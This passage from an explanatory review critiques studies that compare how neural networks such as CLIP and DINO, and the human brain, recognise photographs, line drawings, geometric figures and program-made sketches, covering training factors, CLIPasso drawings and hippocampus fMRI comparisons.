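That average covers all three pairs of formats, and the networks linked photographs with geometric figures less strongly than they linked line drawings with either. The rank for photographs and geometric figures alone may therefore be worse than 2.2. A few items could also account for most of the error. For example, the average would be 2.2 if 20 of the 24 items had rank 1 and the other four had an average rank of 8.2. And if the team chose each network's best layer with the same data that they used to score it, as in the first two experiments, the results slightly overstate how well the networks did.

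Pajot and colleagues conclude that no network reached the human level, but they never measured a human rank. They assumed that people would always rank the right figure first because everyone recognises the figures immediately. Their evidence came from ten adults who named a larger set of geometric figures, of which the team kept only those named correctly more than 90% of the time. Naming a figure is a different task from ordering 24 figures by their similarity to a photograph. A person might know which figure shows a runner and still find a photographed runner more similar to another figure of a body.

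Choosing pictures that people find easy also favours people in the comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a similar problem in research on cropped photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last crop lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but computer vision programs' accuracy by only 14. When later researchers let a network select the crops, the network's accuracy fell considerably and people's fell only a little. Pictures chosen because a network matched them easily could make people look worse.

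Comparing networks is informative even without a human score. Pajot and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a network's average rank from its training method, training set size, number of parameters and architecture. They estimated each property's importance by shuffling its values among the networks and measuring how far *R*², the share of variation that the regression explains, fell. Shuffling the training method lowered *R*² by 0.78, while shuffling the training set size lowered it by only 0.14. DINO training gave the best ranks, followed by CLIP's matching of pictures with text and then ordinary classification.

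Training set size mattered most in the first two experiments. According to the paper's abstract, it was the main factor across all three, but this does not fit the estimates for the third.

Both estimates are uncertain because training method and training-set size are correlated. In the tested networks, size had a correlation of −0.69 with the use of classification, 0.50 with CLIP and 0.25 with DINO. Networks trained by classification mostly had small training sets, so their apparent weakness could be partly due to a lack of pictures. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between methods, larger training sets went with better ranks (*p* = 0.036). Training several networks with different methods on the same pictures would separate the two factors. Comparing Liu's CLIP and DINO models, which were trained on the same 10 million images, could be a first test.

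The larger collections also probably contain more icons, diagrams and children's drawings. Pajot and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and point out that the adults had grown up with such pictures too. It is therefore reasonable to compare the people with the networks, but the comparison can't show whether either would recognise a geometric fish without having seen such pictures.

### Drawings made by programs

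In all these tests, people or simple rules produced the pictures, but a program can also use a network to produce drawings. If people recognise these drawings, the network and the human visual system must respond to some of the same features.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested CLIPasso, which draws a photograph as a set of curves, each a single stroke. It adjusts the curves' end points and control points until CLIP's activations for the drawing are close to those for the photograph. The team ran it on their 2,048 photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and 1,481 people labelled the drawings.

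The program's drawings were about as recognisable as human ones of the same object at the corresponding level of detail. To see whether they also suggested the same wrong answers, the team compared the two sets of labels. With *P* and *Q* for the two distributions of labels and *M* for their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

√(½ Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ))

which is 0 for identical distributions and largest when they have no label in common. The distance was smallest for the most detailed drawings and grew as the drawings became sparser. With few strokes, CLIPasso and people apparently keep different things.

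However, the tasks were not quite the same. The people were limited to 4 seconds and CLIPasso to four strokes. A person can also plan a quick drawing around a lion's most typical features, but CLIPasso had to match one particular photograph, including the pose. The differences in the sparse drawings may therefore come from CLIPasso's task as much as from CLIP's embeddings.

CLIP had probably trained on many drawings, so it is not very surprising that it can guide one. In *Shared Visual Abstractions*, White (2019) had already made recognisable prints using networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. His program varied the position, thickness and ink colour of strokes to find arrangements that gave a chosen class a high score in several networks. He then printed the result and photographed the print.

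A print of a tick made with six networks also scored highly as a tick in seven others. In one of them, it scored higher than all 50 of ImageNet's validation pictures of ticks. But these networks had all trained on the same photographs, and such networks share many of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would see a tick.

White showed twelve students four pairs of prints and asked them to match each pair to a chicken, a tripod, a cabbage or a starfish. All twelve got every pair right. Guessing can't explain this, but the task was easy because the four objects look very different and a student who recognised only some of them could work out the rest by elimination. Asking people to name single prints without a list would be a much harder test.

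Networks trained on photographs misname most drawings made by people, yet White's search found some pictures that people recognise and that networks evidently respond to strongly. The search couldn't measure how much human and artificial vision overlap.

### CLIP and the hippocampus

OpenAI's comparison between concept neurons and concept cells can be tested in another way. The hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, contains concept cells, so its activity might resemble CLIP's embeddings more than those of a network that never learned from text. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, using existing fMRI recordings of five people who had seen each of 50 ImageNet pictures 35 times.

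The team used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain activity with three groups of models. The multimodal group contained CLIP and three other networks trained on pictures or video together with text. The visual group included an ordinary ResNet-50 and networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, and the language group received only the name of the object in each picture. As a group, the multimodal models matched activity in the hippocampus significantly better than either of the other groups. Two of the multimodal models were trained on a fairly small captioned dataset, so a huge training set does not obviously explain the better match.

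The signal was very weak, though. Across the whole hippocampus, different people's patterns did not correlate. They correlated only when the team kept the 30 voxels, or small blocks of tissue, that responded most strongly in each person. The multimodal models explained as much as the data allowed, but this is less impressive because so little could be explained. The direct comparison between CLIP and ResNet-50 was not significant, and the multimodal models also had an advantage in the fusiform region, a visual area outside the hippocampus. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) warns that a better match may show only that multimodal architectures are generally helpful, not that a brain region combines vision with language.

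fMRI also cannot pick out single concept cells, because each voxel contains many cells of different kinds. Since nearly all ImageNet pictures are photographs, the experiment did not test whether the hippocampus, or CLIP, responds to a drawn object as it does to a photographed one. Choksi and colleagues' method could be used to test this if the same people also saw drawings of the 50 objects.
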